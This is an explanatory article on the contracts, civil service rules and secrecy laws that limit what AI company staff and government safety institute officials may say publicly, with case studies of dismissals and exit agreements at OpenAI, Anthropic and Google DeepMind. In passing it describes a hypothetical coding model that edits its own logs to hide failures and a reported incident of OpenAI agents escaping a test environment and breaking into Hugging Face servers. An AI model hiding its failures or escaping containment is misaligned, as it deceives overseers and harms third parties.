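# Speech constraints on researchers inside AI labs and government safety institutes

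## Who can warn the public about AI risk and what limits their speech

Speech constraints on AI researchers are the contracts, workplace rules and laws that limit what people with inside knowledge of advanced AI may tell others. They matter because few people have that knowledge. A company tests a new model before anyone outside can use it, and the people who run the tests see failures that may never appear in a product announcement. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that most evaluations of the most advanced systems then took place inside the companies, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Governments have since gained some access, and the officials who use it face restrictions that company staff do not.

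A public warning is a statement to the press, the public or an open forum that an AI system or an organisation's conduct poses a serious risk. Four groups of people can give one based on private knowledge.

Current company staff know the most because they see training results, internal test reports and the arguments over whether to release a model. If they speak out, they could lose their salary, shares they have not yet earned and, for some, a work visa. Former staff can no longer be dismissed, but they lose access to new inside information when they leave, and many of the promises they made to the company still bind them. They may also hold vested equity, meaning shares or profit units they have already earned, which OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk until 2024.

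Officials at government institutes test models from several companies, often before release. They see less of any one company's decisions than its employees do, but they can compare companies. Outside evaluators, many of them nonprofits, test a model under an agreement with its developer, and the developer decides how much they can learn. The developer may also hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove passages from the evaluator's report, and it can always decline to invite the evaluator back.

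### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025, a change the UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests leading models before their public release, but it is not a regulator, and its founding paper said it was not responsible for any decision to release a model.

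The AI Security Institute's researchers come from industry, universities and nonprofits. Some are direct employees, while others are consultants or on loan from another employer. The institute's 2026 *Expression of Interest* for technical roles offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 and refers them to the Civil Service Code for the standards of behaviour they must meet. Everyone passes a baseline security check, and some posts need a higher clearance. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, also lets the institute appoint some specialists without open competition, as explained in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Departments use such exceptions to bring in scarce skills for a fixed period. A researcher can therefore move from an AI company into the civil service and out again, and carry confidentiality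 duties to each employer into the next job.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST says CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. CAISI works through federal hires, guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Companies bring it their models voluntarily. Its own evaluations are unclassified, though it coordinates with intelligence agencies.

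CAISI recently changed its name again. NIST's page for the centre is now headed Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although the news items below it still use the older abbreviation. In September 2026, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their reports, websites and letters. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms still in use at several departments. The order matters much less than the rules on secrecy, but it shows that the government can decide the wording researchers use when they write for its institutes.

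### Warning, complaining, reporting and leaking

An insider can raise a concern without going to the press, for example by complaining internally. Under the UK government's *Civil Service code*, an official should start with a line manager or, where that is difficult, with an officer nominated by the department to advise on the code. An official who is not satisfied with the response can go to the Civil Service Commission, which will also consider taking a complaint directly. The department must not penalise anyone for raising a concern that they are being required to break the code. If these steps do not resolve the matter and the official still cannot carry out the instructions, the official has to resign.

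The law sometimes treats a report to a regulator, a public body with legal power over the conduct in question, as a protected disclosure. An employer may not punish someone for making a protected disclosure. Telling UK AISI about a dangerous model is not a report to a regulator, because the institute has no regulatory power.

A leak is the release of internal material without permission, often anonymously. A public warning may contain leaked material but does not have to. For example, someone who resigns and says publicly, under their own name, that the industry is moving too fast has not leaked anything.

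In an official reply about leaks, which attached guidance from November 2009, the UK government said that "there can never be circumstances where leaks can be acceptable", arguing that officials already had robust procedures for raising concerns. The argument depends on those procedures, which fit the AI case badly. The civil service route deals with breaches of the civil service code, such as an order to mislead ministers. An official who finds that a private company's model is dangerous has no breach to report unless someone in government is suppressing the finding.

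### Five rules and five questions

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a contract that forbids disclosing an employer's non-public information, whether or not it is true or flattering. An employee who tells a friend that an unreleased model is superb has broken this agreement. A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids critical statements about a company, even when they reveal nothing confidential. A former employee would break this clause by calling the chief executive reckless based on public interviews.

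Publication review is an employer's internal approval of a paper, post or talk before it is made public. Reviewers may look for trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, or material that could embarrass the employer.

Civil service impartiality is the duty of officials to serve governments of any party equally and not to take public positions that would compromise this. A 2010 Act of Parliament requires the Civil Service Code to include this duty. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, points out that ministers can add to the code without a vote in Parliament. In 2015 they added a requirement for ministerial authorisation of contact with the media. A companion rulebook, the UK government's *Civil Service management code* (2013), contains the terms that departments must set for their staff. It requires officials to get approval before making any public statement that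 draws on experience gained in their official work, which for a government scientist amounts to publication review of nearly everything worth saying about the job.

Secrecy law makes some disclosures a crime. The main British statute is the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, which binds present and former Crown servants (including civil servants) and government contractors, including consultants. For most of these people, an unauthorised disclosure about defence, international relations or the work of the intelligence services is an offence only if it is "damaging", a term the Act defines separately for each subject. Members of the intelligence services, and anyone a minister has notified in writing, commit an offence by disclosing any security or intelligence information without authority, even if the disclosure is not damaging. None of the Act's disclosure offences has a public interest defence,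 an omission that an article in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, acknowledges and supports. The United States also has prepublication review, a legally required check for classified material in the writings of people who have or had access to it.

These rules differ on five questions. The answers for the company rules are the usual ones, because individual contracts vary.

| Rule | Facts or opinions? | Before or after speech? | Contract or law? | How long does it last? | Penalty |
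|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Non-public facts | After | Contract | Usually continues after the job ends | Dismissal, a lawsuit, a court order to stop |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, whether fact or opinion | After | Contract | As long as the contract provides, sometimes without end | A lawsuit, or loss of money tied to the agreement |
| Publication review | Both | Before | Employer's policy, backed by the contract | Mostly until the job ends | Delay or refusal; discipline for going around it |
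| Civil service impartiality | Mainly opinions on political matters | Both: permission first, discipline later | Both: statute requires the code, and the code is part of the contract | While in post | Discipline, up to dismissal |
| Secrecy law | Facts in protected classes | After; US prepublication review comes before | Law | No fixed end: former officials remain bound | In Britain, up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |

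The Civil Service Code also forbids British officials to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave the civil service. This duty works like an NDA and covers far more than the Official Secrets Act does, but breaking it is not in itself a crime.

### One researcher, five acts

Ines, a hypothetical researcher, tests a coding model a month before its planned release. In 40 of 1,000 runs, the model fails its task and then edits its own log to hide the failure. Ines considers five options. She could publish the 40 logs, tell a journalist "I am worried about where this is going" without giving details, or say publicly that the company's managers care more about the launch date than about safety. She could also go to a regulator or endorse a bill that would require independent testing before release.

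Her risks depend on who employs her. She might work for the company, under a confidentiality agreement and a publication policy but no non-disparagement clause. She might have left last month and signed an exit agreement that includes a non-disparagement clause. Or she might be an official at UK AISI, which received the model from the company in confidence.

| Act | Company employee | Former employee | UK official |
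|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the logs | Confidentiality; publication review | Confidentiality | Confidentiality; publication review; secrecy law if the material falls in a protected class |
| Says "I am worried", without details | Usually none | Non-disparagement, if the remark points at the company | Publication review; impartiality, if the subject is politically live |
| Criticises management | None of the five | Non-disparagement | Publication review; impartiality |
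| Tells a regulator | Confidentiality, unless whistleblower law overrides it | Confidentiality and perhaps non-disparagement, with the same exception | Confidentiality, and possibly secrecy law, unless her duties or whistleblower law allow the report |
| Endorses the bill | Usually none | Usually none | Impartiality; publication review if she draws on her work |

Publishing the logs is the only act that breaks a rule in every version of the story. For the official, the consequences depend heavily on the purpose of the test. Logs from ordinary bug-fixing in a commercial product are hard to fit into any class of information that the Official Secrets Act protects. If the test was run with the intelligence services to measure how well the model breaks into computer networks, the logs fit easily, because the Act's definition of security or intelligence includes work done in support of those services.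 Even if the same model behaved the same way in both tests, Ines could lose her job for publishing the first set of logs and go to prison for publishing the second.

The official has the least freedom to make a vague remark to a journalist, the mildest of the five acts, because she needs ministerial authorisation to speak to the press at all. The employee needs no authorisation under the five rules, provided the remark reveals no inside information and the company's policy does not cover casual comments. Even then, she may lose her job for criticising her managers, because most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid.

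Going to a regulator is the hardest act to classify. A technical finding that a model doctors its logs does not establish that the company has broken any law. Whether Ines is protected depends on what the company did once it knew, which whistleblower statute applies to her, and whom she tells. If the material is secret, the official faces a further limit under the Act, which gives her lawful authority to disclose it, even to a well-meaning regulator, only "in accordance with" her official duty.

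With the bill, the positions reverse, and company staff are freer to speak than government staff. A company's confidentiality agreement does not cover general opinions on legislation, so a former employee can support the bill freely as long as she does not use her old employer as the bad example. Publicly supporting a contested bill is one of the main things impartiality rules forbid officials to do. Senior officials may not speak in public on matters of national political controversy, and most of their juniors need permission.

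If Ines worked instead for an outside evaluator, her position would resemble the employee's. The contract that gave her employer access to the model might also let the developer remove the 40 logs from the published report, and her employer would have to consider whether objecting could jeopardize its access next year.

### The chilling effect

Ines the employee can say that she is worried without breaking any of the five rules, but she may well say nothing. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for silence caused by fear of a rule or penalty, including silence about things the rule does not forbid.

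Part of the cause is that the researcher cannot tell exactly what she is allowed to say. If journalists know which model she tests, saying "I am worried" might reveal something confidential about it. A lawyer could argue either way, and asking the company's own lawyers would tell the company that she is thinking of speaking. She also risks losing her job, while any benefit from a good warning is spread across the public. It is reasonable for her to say less than the rules may allow, and to be more cautious the less sure she is of what they allow.

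A rule against disclosing facts can also discourage people from voicing opinions the rule permits. Without the logs, Ines has to ask the public to take her warning on trust, while the company can respond with whatever details it chooses to release. She may decide that a warning she cannot support is not worth the trouble it would bring.

Seeing colleagues dismissed can also limit what researchers say. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what the company called a "breach of trust". The three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and OpenAI defended its decision. Researchers who keep the rules have little to fear from the precedent if the company's account is right, but a good deal to fear if the real cause was dissent over safety. Colleagues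 who cannot tell which account is true have a reason to be careful about what they say.

Researchers may also stay silent for reasons other than limits on their speech. A researcher who finds signs of deception in a model might think the next round of training will fix the problem, or trust her colleagues to handle it better than a newspaper would. She might also doubt her own test. If 40 logs in 1,000 look bad, the cause could be a deceptive model or a bug in the logging software, and a careful researcher would want to know which before alarming anyone.

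## Confidentiality duties at AI companies

Almost everyone who joins an AI company signs a confidentiality agreement. A typical one covers code, test results, release dates, customers' names and what managers say in meetings. The employee also promises to use this information only for the company's work, and to return or delete any documents she still has when she leaves.

The usual exceptions to confidentiality duties are narrow. An employee may repeat what the company has already made public, what she knew before she arrived, and what she later learns lawfully from someone else. No standard exception covers information that the public has a strong interest in knowing. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recall in *Congress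 Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

Courts and regulators set some limits on confidentiality agreements. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a former employee out of his line of work. Companies also may not use these agreements to stop staff from reporting securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC in July 2024 that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

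### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects a smaller class of information than confidentiality agreements do, but it can bind people who never signed one. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it. The owner can sue both an employee who discloses the secret in breach of a duty and a rival that uses it knowing about the breach.

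In an ordinary commercial case, criminal prosecutors must also show that the person meant to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the disclosure would harm the owner. A researcher who gives a newspaper a worrying test result fits that description poorly, though the company could still sue her for breach of contract. The 2016 Act also grants immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but this immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists.

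Companies have a reason to write broad confidentiality agreements and enforce them, because the owner of a trade secret must take "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A company that lets its staff discuss its methods with friends at other labs may later struggle to persuade a judge that the methods were secret. A company that responds strictly to a small breach may therefore be exercising ordinary legal caution, even when the person responsible has also caused trouble for management.

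Many alarming facts are not trade secrets. A competitor cannot build anything with the knowledge that managers overruled a safety warning to meet a launch date, but the confidentiality agreement still covers it. Test failures are harder to classify. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is the model for most state laws, and its official commentary extends protection to costly research showing that a process does not work. A finding that some training method makes models deceptive could save a competitor a year of wasted effort, but the public might also badly want to hear about it.

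### Good reasons for secrecy

The clearest case for secrecy is model weights, the numbers that training produces and that together make up the finished model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer has no way to get the copy back.

Security flaws have to be kept secret for a limited time. An engineer who finds one in a company's network, or in software that thousands of other companies use, normally tells whoever can repair it and waits before publishing. Publishing sooner gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

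Evidence that a model has dangerous capabilities may itself be hazardous. To show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to record the help it gave. A summary can convey the result, but the full transcript could help someone trying to make such a weapon. Testers also withhold their questions because later models may be trained on them once they are public, which would make the test invalid.

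Competition is a real reason for confidentiality, though it is the one outsiders tend to trust least. A company may spend a year discovering a better training method that an employee could explain in one sentence. Some safety researchers would add that leaking such a method speeds up every rival, including those that take fewer precautions.

Politicians worried about silence at OpenAI have also wanted the company to keep some information secret. In the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, senators asked how the company handled employees' safety concerns and how it would prevent foreign adversaries from stealing its models and research.

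### When the secret is the evidence

These are all reasons to protect particular details, such as a file, a flaw or a method. A confidentiality agreement covers much more, and a researcher who wants to give a warning has to decide how much detail she can leave out before the warning becomes unconvincing. Ines, the hypothetical researcher whose coding model edited its own logs in 40 of 1,000 runs, could describe her finding in at least four ways.

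| What Ines discloses | What a rival or attacker gains | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A model she tested worried her | Nothing | Nothing |
| A coding model hid its failures by editing its logs | A hint that the behaviour occurs | Whether models already on sale do the same |
| The behaviour appeared in 40 of 1,000 runs before release | The failure rate and some idea of how the company tests | Little, unless the company confirms the number |
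| The 40 logs and the test set-up | Details of the company's systems, perhaps including how to trigger the behaviour | Nearly everything, including whether faulty logging software was to blame |

Her agreement probably covers every version except the vaguest. The second seems to do the company little harm, and a reasonable policy might allow it. But under a typical contract the company decides, and it has a stake in the outcome.

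Companies often use the word "sensitive" in their information policies, which makes it harder to tell what is confidential. How sensitive a detail is depends on who receives it and what they already know. The name of an internal server is meaningless to most people but useful to someone trying to break in. An outside investigator may need that same name to work out how an AI system got out of its test environment.

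Some confidential information concerns a company's decisions and contains no dangerous technical detail. *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman* describes a 2022 trial in India in which Microsoft's Bing search engine used GPT-4, then unreleased, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied that the trial had taken place and reversed itself only after a former OpenAI employee spoke up. The only evidence was the fact that the trial had happened, which was non-public business information, so nobody could have given a warning without disclosing it.

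### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed at the start of October 2026 all worked close to this boundary. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Mikita Balesni worked on the same problem and on tests of alignment, or whether models follow human intentions. He had earlier helped found Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had previously led a team at UK AISI.

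Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. Balesni worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation.

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI accused the three fired employees of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A week later the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals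 to METR. In its statement in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that each of the three had broken policy more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an evaluator. In a public post quoted by ABC News, the company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody told him which messages were at issue or put anything in writing. Balesni said that on his exit call OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He called the stated reasons a pretext and said the company had punished the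 three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In Wang's account, which did not involve METR, OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had failed to do so. She said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

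On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of a September news story about a new OpenAI technique that might make its models harder to monitor. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, an allegation they said nobody had put to them. Most of the letter is about what OpenAI should do next. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, and set clear rules on how staff may work with those groups.

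OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. In an internal memo the company gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies". The researchers wrote that the METR investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and checked with his managers throughout. He therefore did share some material, and his defence depends on whether what remained was sensitive. He and OpenAI could disagree about that even if they agreed on every message he sent.

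By the end of October, OpenAI had not published the policies at issue, the material it said the three had mishandled, or the findings of its investigation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cited an early Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that is right, it helps the company's case, because such details can guide an attacker. But METR was investigating a break-out from that infrastructure and might have needed those details. Nolan also quoted Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, who said that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations and that such disclosures probably should not be protected.

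According to reports later in the month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that had worked with METR on the investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) discussed the dismissals in the context of the three researchers' efforts to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

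The disappearing messages are weaker evidence than they may sound, because plenty of people who care about privacy would use them, as would someone hiding a leak. They may also leave both sides unable to show what the chats contained.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the three people the company had dismissed. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what each had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they sent 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. OpenAI could hardly make that promise without qualification, because "safety information" might include details of an unfixed security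 flaw.

### Two earlier disputes over cause

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future superhuman systems, in April 2024 over an alleged leak, according to the news site The Information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights and methods. He said he sent the memo to members of the board after a security incident, and the human resources department gave him a warning for doing so.

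By his account, the leak was a document of his own ideas about future safety measures. After removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he said was normal at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought OpenAI had already made that timetable public.

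OpenAI said that Aschenbrenner's raising of concerns internally, including with the board, did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Aschenbrenner said the company had told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him, because of the security memo. If so, the alleged leak gave OpenAI grounds to punish him, and the memo led it to choose dismissal.

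His account is much like Balesni's. Each man said he had removed sensitive material before sharing a document, that seeking outside feedback was normal practice, and that the company later disagreed about what could be shared. The resemblance might mean that OpenAI enforces a vague rule when it suits managers, or equally that safety researchers misjudge what is sensitive, perhaps because they know the outside experts well and trust them.

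OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. She denied the accusation. The dispute was not about confidential information. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, present her case as part of a pattern, though they concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation.

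Such a pattern is weak evidence about any single case. Safety staff at a company under this much strain will often have objected to something shortly before they leave, so a dismissal would sometimes follow an objection by chance. The accusation against the executive also has to be judged on its own facts, which the company can hardly publish without exposing the employee who complained.

### When both explanations are true

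A company can dismiss a researcher for a real breach of confidentiality and also be glad to lose that person. This is easier when the rule is broad and people break it often. If half the research staff have discussed unpublished work with friends at other labs, managers have a truthful reason to dismiss almost any of them. They can leave the rule unenforced for years and then apply it to someone they find difficult. The official explanation would be accurate, but it would not explain why they chose that person.

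Employees can also be deceptive. An employee who learns that she is under investigation for a leak has a reason to start raising safety concerns, so that any dismissal will look like retaliation. Her concerns might still be correct, and the public has an interest in whether the danger is real, even if her motives were poor and the company was entitled to dismiss her.

When a company dismisses an employee who has criticized it, a useful test is whether it would have dismissed an uncritical employee for the same act. Outsiders seldom have enough information to tell. The company holds the files and may have good reasons to withhold them, including the privacy of other staff, the risk of a lawsuit and the sensitivity of the information. The former employee can describe her side, but her confidentiality agreement may prevent her from publishing the document that would support it.

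The written rules would be a good place to start if they are dated, since a policy would support OpenAI only if it was already in force when the researchers ignored it in August. Approvals matter as much as the policy. Balesni said he coordinated with board members and senior executives, and Wang said she asked IT to remove her access and reported her mistake within minutes. If so, OpenAI's systems should hold emails and time-stamped requests, and someone with access could probably check both accounts in an afternoon.

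Outsiders can see the timing more easily, but they can also read too much into it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, pointed out that Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea on 12 September, and that OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after its president signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and co-wrote the article on the executive's case, considers this damning. The contrast is awkward, but an offer of official access does not permit staff to share whatever they like through private channels.

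OpenAI has not disclosed when it opened its investigation, which would be a more useful date. An inquiry that began after a researcher annoyed an executive would look worse than one that began with the leak to the press at the start of September, which would have an ordinary explanation.

OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of open criticism. By the researchers' count, 394 of its employees signed a petition on slowing the development of the most advanced AI. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. This tolerance makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed the three simply for voicing alarm. It is weaker evidence on whether the company objected to their closeness to outside investigators, as Korbak and Balesni say they were told.

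Comparing how a company treats similar breaches would be the best way to tell whether it punishes critics more harshly. Suppose 20 employees, two of them public critics, each send an internal document to a friend at another lab, and the company dismisses both critics and one other person. If it had chosen three of the 20 at random, the chance of both critics being among them would have been about 1 in 63. The company might answer that the critics' documents were more damaging, and a reviewer would have to read all 20 to check.

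The House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Any such dismissals would be hard to interpret without knowing whether OpenAI had kept employees who mishandled similar information but had not criticised the company.

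## Non-disparagement clauses

A person can break a non-disparagement clause with criticism drawn entirely from press releases. Whether information is sensitive, which OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagreed about in October 2026, does not matter under such a clause. Suppose a company publishes a policy promising to finish certain safety tests before every release, then publishes a report showing that it released a model with two of those tests unfinished. Any journalist or rival can point out the contradiction, but a former employee who signed the clause cannot, even though she would reveal nothing new and people would take her opinion more seriously.

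Confidentiality agreements restrict most insiders more than non-disparagement clauses do. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later headed research at the evaluator METR, made this point in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post about the company's exit agreements. If people criticise the company based on what they saw at work, they already breach their confidentiality agreement, so the non-disparagement clause matters only when they rely on public information. But without that clause, former employees could use public information to warn people without breaking any promise. Someone who has signed both can say almost nothing unfavourable about the company.

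### When people sign

A recruit accepts a non-disparagement clause in an employment contract along with her salary and holiday terms, before she has seen anything to criticise. If the clause is in an exit agreement, she signs when she knows what she would like to say, and the employer normally pays for the promise with severance money it does not otherwise owe. In a settlement that ends a legal dispute, both sides usually have lawyers, and the company is paying partly for the employee's silence.

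A one-sided non-disparagement clause binds only the employee. A mutual clause also stops the company, or named executives, from disparaging the employee to the press and future employers, which is valuable to someone who left on bad terms. Mutual clauses are harder to undo, because a company that lets a former employee criticise it will probably want to be free to respond.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

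According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement since at least 2017. Signers promised indefinitely not to disparage the company to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke this promise became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. Signers also had to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever".

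Even careful readers disagreed about how far the agreement went, and departing employees without a lawyer had to interpret it themselves. The post treated a neighbouring clause, against interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors and suppliers, as a ban on anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause was only meant to stop people from taking OpenAI's business contacts, and the post's writers conceded that he might be right.

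OpenAI employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars. Business Insider reported that the language had been standard since 2019. An ordinary severance agreement offers new money in exchange for a new promise, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned.

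Departing OpenAI staff had little time to find a lawyer before deciding whether to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who reviewed two cases in which the documents expired after seven days. Business Insider reported that OpenAI pushed back against at least two people who asked for more time. When one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, the company stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. OpenAI was a private company, and staff could sell only on the occasions it allowed, so anyone it excluded could not turn their equity into cash, however much it was worth on paper.

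Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in the spring of 2024, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders to handle human-level AI responsibly. The secrecy term bound only those who had signed, so he could describe what the company had asked of him. In her first report, published in mid-May, Piper explained that the agreement barred former staff who signed it from ever criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed.

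Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He added that the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then published a second report based on leaked company documents. Gizmodo noted that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving the company the power to take back former employees' vested equity. His signature makes his ignorance harder to believe, because the papers concerned who could keep shares worth millions. It does not prove that he knew, since chief executives do sign documents they have not read closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault.

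On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was removing the clauses from its exit paperwork and releasing former staff from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The exception probably applied to a few people who had negotiated their own terms. Senior staff are the most likely to have done that, and they may also know the most.

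The release had other gaps. In the wording that Bloomberg published, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's units but did not promise to let critics sell them. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", and told others only that it was releasing them from two of its provisions. Barnes pointed out that her agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, and she was unsure how much legal force an email from the company had.

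Some people who had been released from non-disparagement agreements could not announce it. One former employee, commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, had wanted to tell the public about his release, but realised he might still have a duty not to reveal that the agreement had existed. He said nothing until he had written to the human resources department and received permission. He acknowledged that he might have been unusually cautious, but he was following the text he had signed.

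### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had used such clauses too. In mid-2024, a writer on the forum LessWrong said, citing private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company or reveal the promise. He knew of no threat to take away vested equity.

One of Anthropic's co-founders replied on the same forum in July. He said that Anthropic had never tied such promises to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company now thought this routine use conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since the start of June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against someone who raised safety concerns.

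An Anthropic employee who refused to sign gave up extra money in the form of severance, while an OpenAI employee who refused risked losing what she had already earned. This difference matters to the person deciding but less to the public, who in both cases heard nothing and did not know that a contract was the reason. Anthropic's assurance was also limited to safety, so a former employee who wanted to criticise the company's lobbying or its military customers would first have to decide whether that counted as safety.

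### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, included a lifelong non-disparagement clause in its UK employment contracts, so staff accepted it when they were hired. The clause became widely known in autumn 2026 because one engineer decided to ignore it.

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. Google has said that its Israeli work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Liguori then objected to a classified AI contract that Google signed with the Pentagon in April 2026. More than 600 employees, including Liguori, had petitioned Google's chief executive against the contract. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon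 Contract*, reported that she stopped work the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October with a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human".

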